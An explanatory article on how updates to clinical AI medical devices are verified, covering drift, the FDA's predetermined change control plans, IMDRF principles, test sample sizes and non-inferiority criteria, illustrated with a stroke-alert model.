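# Monitoring clinical AI models that keep changing: how much prospective data it takes to verify an update

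## Clinical AI that changes after release

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help find, diagnose or predict disease. Some models analyze scans or heart tracings, while others warn of sepsis or pick out polyps during a colonoscopy. A developer builds a model by fitting it to the records of past patients and then tests it on other patients. If the software counts as a medical device, the developer usually needs clearance from a regulator before selling it. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

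A clinical AI model may change after a hospital buys it. The maker may retrain it on more patients, rebuild it, adapt it to a new type of scanner or move the threshold at which it raises an alert. Any such change to a deployed model, whether by the maker or a supplier, is an update. Makers usually intend updates to improve the model, but some make it worse, for everyone or for one group of patients. So each update needs checking, and detecting a real loss of performance requires enough patients whose true diagnosis is known. Developers, hospitals and regulators are still working out how many patients that is, how recent the cases must be, and how much checking must happen before release.

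### A stroke alert as an example

One example is a model that detects large vessel occlusion, a kind of stroke in which a clot blocks one of the main arteries of the brain. The longer the clot remains, the more brain tissue dies. The patient has a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the arteries, and the model gives the scan a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the software alerts the stroke team. The FDA authorized the first such product in 2018. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 85 later clearances in the category of triage software that this authorization created.

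Suppose a hospital runs the model on 1,000 patients (the numbers are invented). To judge the results, the hospital needs a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the truth about each case. This could be a biopsy or, for the stroke model, a reading by a panel of specialists who have not seen the model's output. Say the panel finds a blocked artery in 100 patients, the confirmed positives. The model flags 90 of them, so its sensitivity is 90%. It raises no alert for 810 of the 900 patients without a blocked artery, so its specificity is also 90%. The other 90 are false alarms, so half of the model's 180 alerts are wrong despite its high sensitivity and specificity.

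Both figures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more strokes but produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the curve as a single number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a blocked artery gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, a maker could raise the one in use and cut sensitivity from 90% to 80% without changing the AUC.

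A model is well calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that roughly one in five patients who score about 0.2 turn out to have a blocked artery. Halving every score would ruin the calibration and, at a fixed threshold, eliminate many alerts. The AUC would not change, because the patients would still be in the same order. A test of an update that reports only the AUC can therefore miss both the poor calibration and the lost alerts.

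### Drift, updates and continuous learning

A model's performance can change even if nobody changes the model. This is called drift, and it happens when patients, equipment or clinical practice come to differ from those in the training data. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the British device regulator. It classifies drift by which statistical distribution has changed. Here, X stands for the inputs (the scan) and y for the outcome (whether an artery is blocked).

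- Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs. The hospital buys a scanner that produces sharper images.
- Target drift is a change in P(y), the distribution of outcomes. The hospital becomes a referral center, and a larger share of its scans show a blocked artery.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), the relation between the two. Neurologists decide that blockages in smaller arteries now count, so the same scan gets a different correct answer.

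A fall in sensitivity or AUC does not show which of these has happened. The effect can be large. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an evaluation of a breast-screening AI in which a software update to the mammography machines slightly changed the images. The rate at which women were called back for more tests tripled, even though the AI model had not changed.

Unlike drift, an update is a deliberate change. The maker usually tests a new version and releases it, and that version then stays fixed until the next release. Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was updated this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026), the retrained version had to meet the same preset targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and in subgroups of patients it could not do worse than the original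 by more than an agreed amount. The line between drift and updates is not always clear in the literature. Rotalinti and colleagues classify a changed alert threshold as concept drift, but it seems more useful to call it an update, because the maker chose it and could have tested it first.

In continuous learning, the model adjusts its own parameters as it processes patients, so there is no release date and no fixed version to test. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) uses "adaptive" for algorithms that may change as they meet new data, while *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (2026) also applies the word to scheduled retraining. The opposite of adaptive is "locked". The FDA defines a locked algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input and does not change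 with use. A locked model can still receive updates. For example, Fibresolve is locked, and its maker has retrained it.

Drift can affect any model on the market, and discrete updates are the normal way for a product to change. Continuous learning in patient care is rare, if it exists at all among authorized devices. Gerke and colleagues reported that every AI device the FDA had reviewed by 2020 was locked, and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026) still describes most deployed medical AI as effectively locked. China does not allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026), and *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions. There may be exceptions, but the FDA's public list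 of AI devices can't be used to identify them because it gives only names, dates and categories. In practice, then, the task is to verify discrete updates while drift continues.

### Archived cases and new ones

Suppose the maker of the stroke model finishes retraining it in March. Scans that hospitals had already archived by then are retrospective data. Scans from April onward are prospective data, provided that the maker had finalized the update beforehand and written down which patients to include, how to determine the correct answer for each scan, and what result would count as a pass.

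The archive is cheap and quick to use, and it may already contain hundreds of confirmed strokes. But developers may have looked at it, or tried ten versions and kept the one that happened to do best on it. It also reflects last year's scanners and patients. Cases from after March cannot have influenced the update, but collecting them means waiting for people to have strokes.

The distinction between premarket and postmarket evidence is separate from the one between prospective and retrospective evidence. Makers gather premarket evidence before a product may go on sale, and postmarket evidence comes in afterwards. A premarket study can be prospective if it follows new patients, and a hospital that reviews last year's alerts is doing postmarket work with retrospective data. Updates make the premarket/postmarket distinction less clear because the old version is already in use. A hospital can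 run the new version silently beside it on live patients and collect prospective evidence before the new version is released.

Prospective testing is uncommon even for whole devices. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to read 1,227 of the public summaries that accompany FDA decisions. About 10% described prospective validation, and that share hardly changed over the years, while the share describing tests at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. The 10% is approximate because human annotators found that about 82% of the summaries they checked with a "prospective" label from the language model were labeled correctly. For radiology alone, *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found prospective testing for 33 of 717 devices, or 5%.

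Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a stricter standard by looking for registered prospective trials. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had one, and three had been through a study of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The figures differ mainly because the definitions do. A summary may mention prospective sample collection even if there was no registered trial, and the samples were possibly collected before the final version of the model existed. None of these counts separates updates from first versions, so they provide little evidence of how makers test a change.

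### How a device reaches the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the route to market depends mostly on the class and on whether a similar device is already on sale. Moderate-risk devices usually go through 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a lawfully marketed device, known as the predicate. De Novo classification is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. A successful request creates a new category, and later products can cite the device as their predicate. Premarket approval (PMA) is for high-risk devices and requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The 2018 stroke alert went through De Novo, and the 85 clearances that followed it were 510(k)s.

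Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorizations through June 2026 on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. Of these, 1,553 were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were PMAs. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Each newly cleared version of a product gets its own entry, so the authorizations cover only about 1,195 distinct devices, judging by their names. The list is not exhaustive. It also leaves out software that Congress has excluded from the legal definition of a device, including some decision-support tools whose reasoning a clinician can check independently.

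The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. If the maker then changes the device in a way that could affect safety or effectiveness, the evidence on file no longer describes the product in use. The FDA has therefore generally required a new 510(k) or, for devices with premarket approval, a PMA supplement. Since 2022, US law has also provided for the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a maker sets out planned changes and their tests for the FDA to authorize in advance.

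China has a different rule for which changes need regulatory review. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a change to the algorithm itself normally needs review, but retraining on new data needs it only if performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. This gives makers a strange incentive to collect fewer cases, because a small study will often miss a real difference, which makes the retraining more likely to pass as a minor change.

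### The update problem

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) named the underlying dilemma the "update problem" in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, published in *Science*. Once a regulator has found an algorithm safe and effective, it must decide whether to authorize only the version it examined or also allow one that can learn and adapt to new conditions. Drift may leave a frozen model out of date, but if the model can change freely, nobody has checked the version in use.

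In the manuscript of their article, Babic and colleagues argued that the debate over locked and adaptive algorithms missed the central risks, which they traced to drift and to the instability of the models themselves. They doubted that choosing a side would help much, and advised putting continuous monitoring ahead of plans written in advance for future changes. US law has since formally recognized those plans, though monitoring also has advocates.

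For years, makers mostly left their models unchanged after release. Gerke and colleagues pointed to the cost of another review and to the risk that proposing an update signals a deficiency in the current product, which is awkward if the FDA then refuses the update or takes a long time to decide. Makers in Europe also faced long waits. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, cite a July 2023 survey of 35 of the bodies that certify devices there, of which only seven offered an audit within a year. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026) reports that the burden of reassessment still often leads makers to sell static models in the EU.

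*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed FDA documents for 416 AI devices, up to July 2023. It counted a new authorization as an update if the manufacturer had cited its own earlier AI device, in the same product category, as the predicate. By that measure, 101 devices had received at least one update. Manufacturers reported retraining on new data for only six of them, and for three of those six they did not say how much data they used. Far more often, they added a prediction task (55 cases), for example by extending a wrist fracture detector to ankles and elbows.

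The count of six is probably too low. Another 22 devices had model changes that the documents describe only in phrases like "additional algorithmic enhancements", which could well include retraining. Changes released without a new submission would not appear in these documents. The count is also out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated it, although the FDA's list has roughly tripled since late 2022. Alshahrani's data offer a partial substitute. Of the 1,614 entries, 419 are repeat listings of products already on the list, so makers do return to the FDA, but the list does not record what they changed.

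Retraining a model for one hospital can also make it less accurate at another. Wu and colleagues trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from one of three US hospitals, then retrained each on 5,000 images from another. Performance improved at the new hospital in every case, by 0.075 AUC on average, but fell at the original hospital in every case, by 0.176 on average. Their method simply continued training on the new images. González and colleagues note that mixing in some of the old cases, where privacy law and storage allow it, has helped models keep what they had learned, so developers might avoid the worst of these losses. Testing only at the new hospital would miss the loss at the original one. When the model from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland was retrained on images from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, its AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.883 in Boston but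 dropped from 0.835 to 0.691 in Maryland.

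## Change protocols approved in advance

In a PCCP, the maker describes an update it expects to make, the test it will run and the results the new version must reach before release (the acceptance criteria). The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, before the maker has built the update. If the update later meets the criteria, the maker can release it without another FDA review.

The FDA therefore approves a test before anyone knows the result, and it may never examine that result. A demanding test can replace a review, but a weak one could let through an update that a reviewer would have stopped.

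### From a 2019 proposal to law

The FDA set out the idea in an April 2019 discussion paper, which proposed a plan with two parts. In the "pre-specifications", the maker would state what it intended to change. In the "algorithm change protocol", it would explain how it would make and test each change. According to the Congressional Research Service, the proposal concerned software as a medical device, meaning software that counts as a device on its own (like the stroke alert) rather than as part of a machine.

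At that time no statute mentioned such plans, but the FDA let some makers include them anyway (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker now needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The change must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify it if the device does not work as planned. The law covers all devices, with or without AI.

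The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. In a webinar the following month, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials explained that the final version applies to all AI, not only machine learning, and has more advice on labeling, version numbers and which types of submission can include a plan. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

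The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) mentions only one change, the removal of references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The FDA's December 2024 text had taken its definition of AI from a Biden executive order and cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, including in a footnote on which patient characteristics makers should consider when they collect data. The agency's page for the reissued guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same contents for a plan and the same routes to market. The revision therefore appears to be political and to have little effect on how a maker tests an update.

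### What a plan contains

The guidance keeps both parts of the 2019 proposal under new names and adds a third:

- The description of modifications lists the updates the maker intends to make, with the reason for each.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each of them.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the updates, alone and together.

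The FDA recommends that the description include only a limited number of specific changes. It considers three types generally suitable: retraining on new data of the same kind to improve performance, extending the device to new sources of input, and adapting it to a particular group of patients within the population it already serves. For the stroke alert, a plan might list yearly retraining to reduce false alarms and support for another manufacturer's CT scanners. The maker should also say how often it expects to release updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version or some will get one adapted to their own patients.

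The FDA will consider plans that cover continuous learning, but warns that they add complexity. It suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go. At the FDA webinar, an official strongly encouraged makers to discuss these plans with the agency before submitting them.

The intended-use limit excludes many updates that makers want. In one of the FDA's examples, a company sells software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The company trains the model to detect collapsed lungs as well, and the new function is as accurate as the old one. It still needs a new submission because its plan did not include this function. Added tasks like this one were by far the most common type of update that Wu and colleagues found. PCCPs are a better fit for retraining, which makers have so far brought to the FDA much less often.

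In the impact assessment, the maker first compares the device with each update applied separately against the device with no updates. The maker then has to consider how one update affects another. If the stroke model passes its tests after retraining on scans from the original scanners, and an earlier version passed its tests on the new scanners, neither test shows that the retrained model works on the new scanners. The FDA therefore also asks the maker to assess the cumulative effect of all the planned updates.

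### The modification protocol

The protocol has four components, which the FDA calls data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. An appendix to the guidance lists questions for the maker to consider under each one.

Data management covers where the cases come from and how the maker will use them. Developers fit the model to training data, use tuning data to choose between candidate versions, and measure how well the chosen version performs on test data. The FDA wants makers to sequester the test data, which means the model's developers cannot access them. The test cases should represent the patients the device is for and should generally come from several hospitals that did not supply training or tuning data. For the stroke alert, the maker could set aside scans from three such hospitals and have a separate team hold them.

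Sequestration is harder to maintain when a maker uses the same test set for several updates. If developers learn that version 3 missed strokes in older patients in the test set, they can adjust version 4 until it catches those strokes, even if it is no better at detecting strokes in other older patients. The FDA does not forbid reuse, but it asks how the maker will keep developers from learning too much about the test set.

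The maker must also justify its reference standard and say whether it differs from the one used for the original authorization. A new standard could make an update look better or worse just by changing what counts as a correct answer. For similar reasons, the FDA asks how the maker will add newer cases or replace old ones as patients and medical practice change.

The retraining component identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a date, a certain number of new cases or evidence of drift. A maker that plans to change the model's architecture, for example by adding layers to a neural network, should also justify that change.

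In the performance evaluation, the maker specifies the study design, performance measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests for each update. The FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the latest version and the original. A comparison with only the latest version could miss a gradual decline, because each update might be slightly worse than the one before. The maker should also explain how it will check that a gain in sensitivity has not caused an unacceptable loss of specificity, and which high-risk patient groups it will examine separately.

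The FDA also asks makers whether they expect mistakes in the reference standard to be unrelated to the model's mistakes or shared with them. If the specialists reading the stroke scans make unrelated mistakes, some correct alerts will count as errors and the model will usually look worse than it is. If the specialists overlook the same faint blockages as the model, those misses will count as correct answers and the model will look better than it is.

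Update procedures cover installation, communication with users and monitoring after release. The FDA anticipates that makers will monitor safety and performance as they release updates. It asks how they would detect a decline in a subgroup of patients and whether they could restore the previous version if something went wrong. But it also asks whether the maker has a risk-based plan to monitor performance in practice "and, if not, why it is not necessary". A maker could therefore propose a plan without such monitoring if it can persuade the reviewers that it isn't needed.

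### What happens when an update fails

The FDA wants the protocol to state that if an update misses its acceptance criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker will record the failure and not release the update. However, the maker may run the test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the specifics of the plan. Retesting seems reasonable if, for example, a hospital exported its scans in the wrong format.

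The guidance sets no limit on the number of repeat tests, and each repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an update that should fail has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If the maker runs three independent tests and accepts the update if it passes any of them, the chance of acceptance rises to about 14%. A careful plan would define in advance which problems justify another test.

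A maker generally needs a new submission before it releases a significant change outside its plan. Without one, the device may count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or get a court injunction. For changes that follow the plan, the maker keeps the test records in its own quality system. If it later submits a new version of the device for another reason, it should summarize the updates already made, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again.

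A company that uses the device as the predicate for its own 510(k) must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized, without any changes made under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later 510(k).

### One change inside a plan and one outside

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units that analyzes heart rhythm, blood pressure and other signals, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The maker's plan includes retraining the software on more data to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate than the original, and its sensitivity must not fall below the original's by more than the non-inferiority margin.

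The FDA leaves the values blank in its example, but says a real plan should give specific criteria whenever possible. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points. The new version would then need a sensitivity above 87%, allowing for chance, and fewer false alarms than the original. In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria, so the maker updates the labeling, informs users, documents the change and releases it without a new submission.

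In the second scenario, the maker retrains the model and finds that its sensitivity and false-alarm rate have not changed, but that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, which requires a new submission because the plan's test measured whether the software recognizes instability at its onset, and the plan did not specify how to test predictions. A study of early warnings would have to define, for example, how many hours ahead a warning can come and still count as correct.

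Even an update listed in a plan can require a new submission if the maker departs from the plan's protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has permission to retrain it for patients with a particular condition. The maker does so, but cannot use the reference standard in the protocol and substitutes a different one, so the update needs a new submission. This strictness is useful because a maker that could change the reference standard after seeing the data could easily turn a fail into a pass.

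### The international principles

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include regulators from the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90) in August 2026 after a public consultation. The document covers all medical device software, not only AI. It creates no legal requirements, but regulators can draw on it when they write their own rules.

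Under the IMDRF's five principles, a plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. British, Canadian and American regulators published five guiding principles for PCCPs in 2023, and N90 lists them among its references. An IMDRF plan has essentially the same three parts as an FDA plan, except that the IMDRF calls the modification protocol a "change plan".

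In the passage most useful for verifying updates, the IMDRF wants acceptance criteria to be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". A promise that performance will "remain acceptable" would not be quantitative. A rise of 0.01 in AUC is quantitative, but it may not be clinically meaningful if the stroke team receives the same alerts as before. The IMDRF does not define "statistically sound", but at a minimum the criterion should account for chance, so that a maker cannot pass just because the model got a few easy cases.

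The IMDRF agrees with the FDA that the maker needs a way to block updates that miss their criteria. It also says that plans should include ongoing monitoring of cumulative changes. But it is less specific than the FDA about the test itself. The FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the latest one, while the IMDRF says that the changed software should continue to meet the performance requirements of the version the regulator authorized.

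### The number and age of the test cases

Neither the FDA document nor the IMDRF document specifies how many cases a maker needs to test an update, and neither requires prospective data. The FDA's appendix includes the question "How will the sample size be determined?" It also asks whether the maker will collect data prospectively or retrospectively, and either is allowed. The IMDRF asks for a description of the data and the statistical tests, but does not ask about sample size.

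The FDA expects makers to collect new data for their updates, but the data need not be prospective. The FDA counts data as new if the maker did not use it to develop the original device, so scans that have sat in another hospital's archive for five years would qualify. The agency also asks whether "database testing", meaning a test on stored cases, is enough to address the risks of an update. It may not be if users have to interact with the device for the test to be meaningful. This suggests that the FDA regards testing on archived cases as a normal option that sometimes needs a supplement.

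The same criterion can be strict or lenient depending on the number of cases in the test. Suppose the plan for the stroke alert requires a sensitivity of at least 90% in the test, and an update has reduced the true sensitivity to 80%. With 20 confirmed positives in the test set, the update passes if it flags at least 18, and it has about a 21% chance of doing so. With 200 confirmed positives, it must flag at least 180, and the chance is below 0.1%.

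A maker can write the criterion so that a small test is hard to pass. In the patient-monitor example, the new version's sensitivity must be *statistically* within the margin, so an estimate inside the margin is not enough by itself. With too few cases, the confidence interval would be wide, and the update would probably fail even if it were fine. But the maker also proposes the margin, and a wide margin would make up for a small number of cases.

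There are good reasons not to require the same number of cases for every update. Blocked arteries are common among patients scanned for suspected stroke, while a screening program may have to examine hundreds of people to find one cancer. A new alert threshold also raises different questions from a completely retrained model. FDA reviewers see the maker's proposal before they authorize the plan, and they can ask for more cases. But the maker still proposes the number of cases, how recent they must be, the margin and the statistical test, and outsiders cannot follow the negotiation that decides the outcome.

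Makers that do want prospective data may need permission to collect them. At the FDA webinar, a member of an ethics board asked whether studies under a PCCP would need an investigational device exemption, which allows a company to study an unauthorized device on patients. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that it would depend on the case, but most such studies would probably pose no significant risk and so would not need one. He added that a change risky enough to require an exemption would probably be too significant for a PCCP anyway. The exemption requirement should therefore not be much of an obstacle to prospective testing for many updates, although an ethics board may still have to review the study.

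### Europe and Japan

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release, a category that can include medical devices. If the provider specified a change in advance and documented it at the first conformity assessment, the change does not count as a "substantial modification" and does not trigger another assessment. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. The following month it proposed a revision of the EU's device regulations that would also allow change plans agreed in advance with the bodies that certify devices.

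Japan has had a comparable system, called IDATEN, since 2020. Once the regulator confirms a maker's plan for future changes, the maker can carry them out by notifying the regulator instead of applying for approval each time.

In June 2025, the law firm Morgan Lewis described the global adoption of PCCPs as "burgeoning" in *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel*. The IMDRF was more cautious a year later, warning that some countries may not accept these plans and that others may not allow versions adapted to a single hospital. Countries also disagree about which changes need a regulator's permission, so the same plan may cover too much in one country and too little in another. A maker that sells the stroke alert worldwide might be able to release an update in the United States months before it can elsewhere, and would then have to support two versions.

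### Few makers have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 and checked each for an authorized PCCP. They found 794 devices, of which 43 (5.4%) had one, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023. These counts do not show how many updates makers have released under the plans.

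Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and conclude that makers face barriers nobody has yet identified. Timing may explain part of it, since the FDA did not finalize its guidance until December 2024, near the end of the second of the three years. The work involved may also deter makers. The IMDRF notes that a plan takes extra time to write and can delay a product's launch, and suggests that makers could instead include it with their first submission for a change. Officials at the FDA webinar also confirmed that adding a plan to a device already on the market requires a new marketing submission.

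Many makers may also have little use for a PCCP. A company whose next product will detect a new condition will need a new submission with or without a plan. Plans are optional, and the FDA can authorize a device without one if it and the company cannot agree on the plan. A company under pressure to launch may prefer to leave out the plan from the start. But the FDA recently denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, so makers of that software still have a reason to plan ahead.

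Dabek and colleagues also examined the public documents for the 43 plans. According to Eglovitch, these documents included a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four elements appeared for 72%. Among the plans that described how the maker would notify users, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, 33% on messages in the software and 30% on direct correspondence. If a change to the instructions were the only notice, a clinician who did not reread them could easily miss an update.

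These percentages measure only whether a document mentions an element. A summary can describe a protocol without saying whether the test will use 50 cases or 5,000. The FDA's recommendations allow this. They call for public summaries to cover the planned modifications, testing methods, performance requirements and how users will learn of changes, but they do not specifically mention the number of test cases. Makers may also withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

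A hospital may learn more after an update than before it. The FDA recommends that, after a maker releases a change under its plan, the labeling summarize the device's current performance and describe the data, including test data, behind the change. A hospital deciding whether to install the updated stroke alert could look there for the number of confirmed strokes in the test and the dates of the scans. If the labeling gives neither, the hospital would have to ask the maker.

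## What it means to verify an update

Suppose the maker replies that its test included 200 confirmed strokes, all from this year. The hospital still doesn't know what the test established, because "verified" can mean several things, and each needs different data:

- **The update runs as specified.** The software reads the scans correctly and applies the intended threshold. Engineers can check this by running stored scans and comparing the scores with the expected ones, without knowing any diagnoses.
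- **The update is no worse than before.** The maker needs cases with a reference standard, the output of both versions on those cases, and a limit on how much loss still counts as "no worse".
- **The update is better.** The maker needs the same kind of data but more of it, since proving a gain is harder than ruling out a sizable loss.
- **Patients do better.** Someone has to compare what happens to patients under each version, for example how many live independently three months after a stroke.

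Engineers often reserve the word "verification" for checking that software runs as specified, and call the rest "validation".

A new version of a stroke-detection model can run exactly as specified and still miss more strokes than the old one. Catching more strokes doesn't help patients if a radiologist would have found the extra ones just as quickly. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports that ContaCT, a stroke alert the FDA authorized in 2018, had 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity and notified specialists significantly faster than standard care did. Faster notification matters more directly to patients than sensitivity does, but it is still not a measure of recovery. An outcome study for every retraining would rarely be practical, so most tests of updates will probably measure only accuracy.

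### Superiority and non-inferiority

A superiority test checks whether an update is better than the old version, and a non-inferiority test checks whether it is worse by less than a chosen margin, ε. Let Δ be the new version's true sensitivity minus the old version's. The superiority test assumes that Δ is zero or less, the non-inferiority test assumes that Δ is −ε or less, and the update passes either test only if the data make that test's assumption implausible. In practice, the maker calculates a confidence interval for Δ. The update passes the superiority test if the whole interval lies above zero, and the non-inferiority test if it all lies above −ε.

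With a margin of three percentage points, a test might produce any of these results:

| Estimated change in sensitivity (points) | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +0.5 to +3.5 | Superior, and therefore also non-inferior |
| −0.5 | −2 to +1 | Non-inferior |
| −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | Non-inferior, but almost certainly worse |
| 0 | −5 to +5 | Inconclusive |

An update can be called "non-inferior" even if it made the model slightly worse. In the inconclusive case, the two versions performed identically, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of five points. The update would therefore fail a non-inferiority test, although the same result would count as no significant change under China's rule on retraining.

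### Better on one measure and no worse on the others

An update usually affects several performance measures at once. Feng and colleagues propose that an update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one. If m is performance on a measure and ε is the margin set for that measure, the new version must satisfy m(new) ≥ m(old) − ε on every measure and m(new) > m(old) on at least one.

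A maker can satisfy this rule without improving the model. Suppose the stroke model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the maker only raises the alert threshold. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without a blocked artery, sensitivity might fall to 87.7% while specificity rises to 92%. The model is still on the same ROC curve. With margins of three points, the update meets the rule and would pass a large enough test.

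Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with a blocked artery, the new threshold would prevent 18 false alarms and miss about two more strokes, or roughly eight false alarms avoided for each additional missed stroke. A stroke team that would accept eight false alarms to catch one more stroke should reject the update. The FDA's patient-monitor example has the same weakness. It requires fewer false alarms and a sensitivity within the margin, so the maker might pass by making the alarm slightly less sensitive.

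Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found something similar in real patient records. Their study, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predict complications after surgery, using 1.7 million cases from US veterans' hospitals. They recalibrated the model for hospital readmission six times as its calibration drifted. This restored its calibration and accuracy to their original levels or better, but its sensitivity fell below its original level. Rescaling the scores while keeping the threshold fixed has much the same effect as changing the threshold. And because more than 90% of the patients were not readmitted, overall accuracy depended mainly on specificity.

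The rule can also reject a better model. Under the same assumption about the scores, a new version with 86% sensitivity and 97% specificity has a higher ROC curve than the original, but it fails because its sensitivity is four points lower. With a lower threshold, it could reach about 93% on both measures and pass easily.

Feng and colleagues suggest choosing margins that favor updates that move to a better ROC curve. But any margin above zero still allows a small enough trade between sensitivity and specificity along the old curve. They consider a margin of zero too strict in some situations because it can block updates that improve one measure and leave another unchanged. A maker could also test whether sensitivity improves at the old version's specificity, but it would still have to test the threshold that hospitals will use.

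### Which version to compare against

Suppose the first authorized version of the stroke model had 90% sensitivity, the current version has 94%, and the proposed one has 89%. With a three-point margin and a large test, the proposed version would pass against the first version and fail against the current one. The FDA advises comparing an update with both. The comparison with the current version protects improvements that hospitals already rely on, and the comparison with the first version helps catch a gradual decline, which biostatisticians call bio-creep.

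A manufacturer might prefer a third comparator, care without AI. Feng and colleagues note that a manufacturer could defend testing only against the first version by arguing that the law requires only that a model beat care without it. An update could meet that standard even after losing most of the model's advantage. But care without AI is the right comparator for deciding whether to keep using the software at all, because if drift has already made the current version useless, an update can be "no worse" than that version and also be useless.

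Whichever earlier version the maker chooses for comparison, it should run that version and the update on the same recent cases. The sensitivity in the original authorization was measured on other patients, who may have been easier or harder to diagnose. In the study by Davis and colleagues, the original readmission model's sensitivity rose over the years although nobody had changed the model. The updated model's loss of sensitivity was therefore larger when compared with the original's results on current patients than with its first test results.

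When an update both retrains a model and gives it new inputs, the maker sometimes needs to separate the effects of the two changes. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied an update that added laboratory results to a model for emergency departments. They compared the updated model with one retrained on the same patients without the laboratory results. Retraining alone changes how a model ranks some patients, so a comparison with the old version would have mixed that effect with the effect of the laboratory results.

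### How much loss is acceptable

A margin of three percentage points is easier to judge as a number of patients. In a hospital network that treats 500 people with blocked arteries each year, it allows up to 15 more missed alerts. How much harm those do depends on how soon someone reads the scans. A missed alert causes little delay if a radiologist reads every scan within minutes, but it could cause a delay of hours at a small hospital with nobody to read scans at night.

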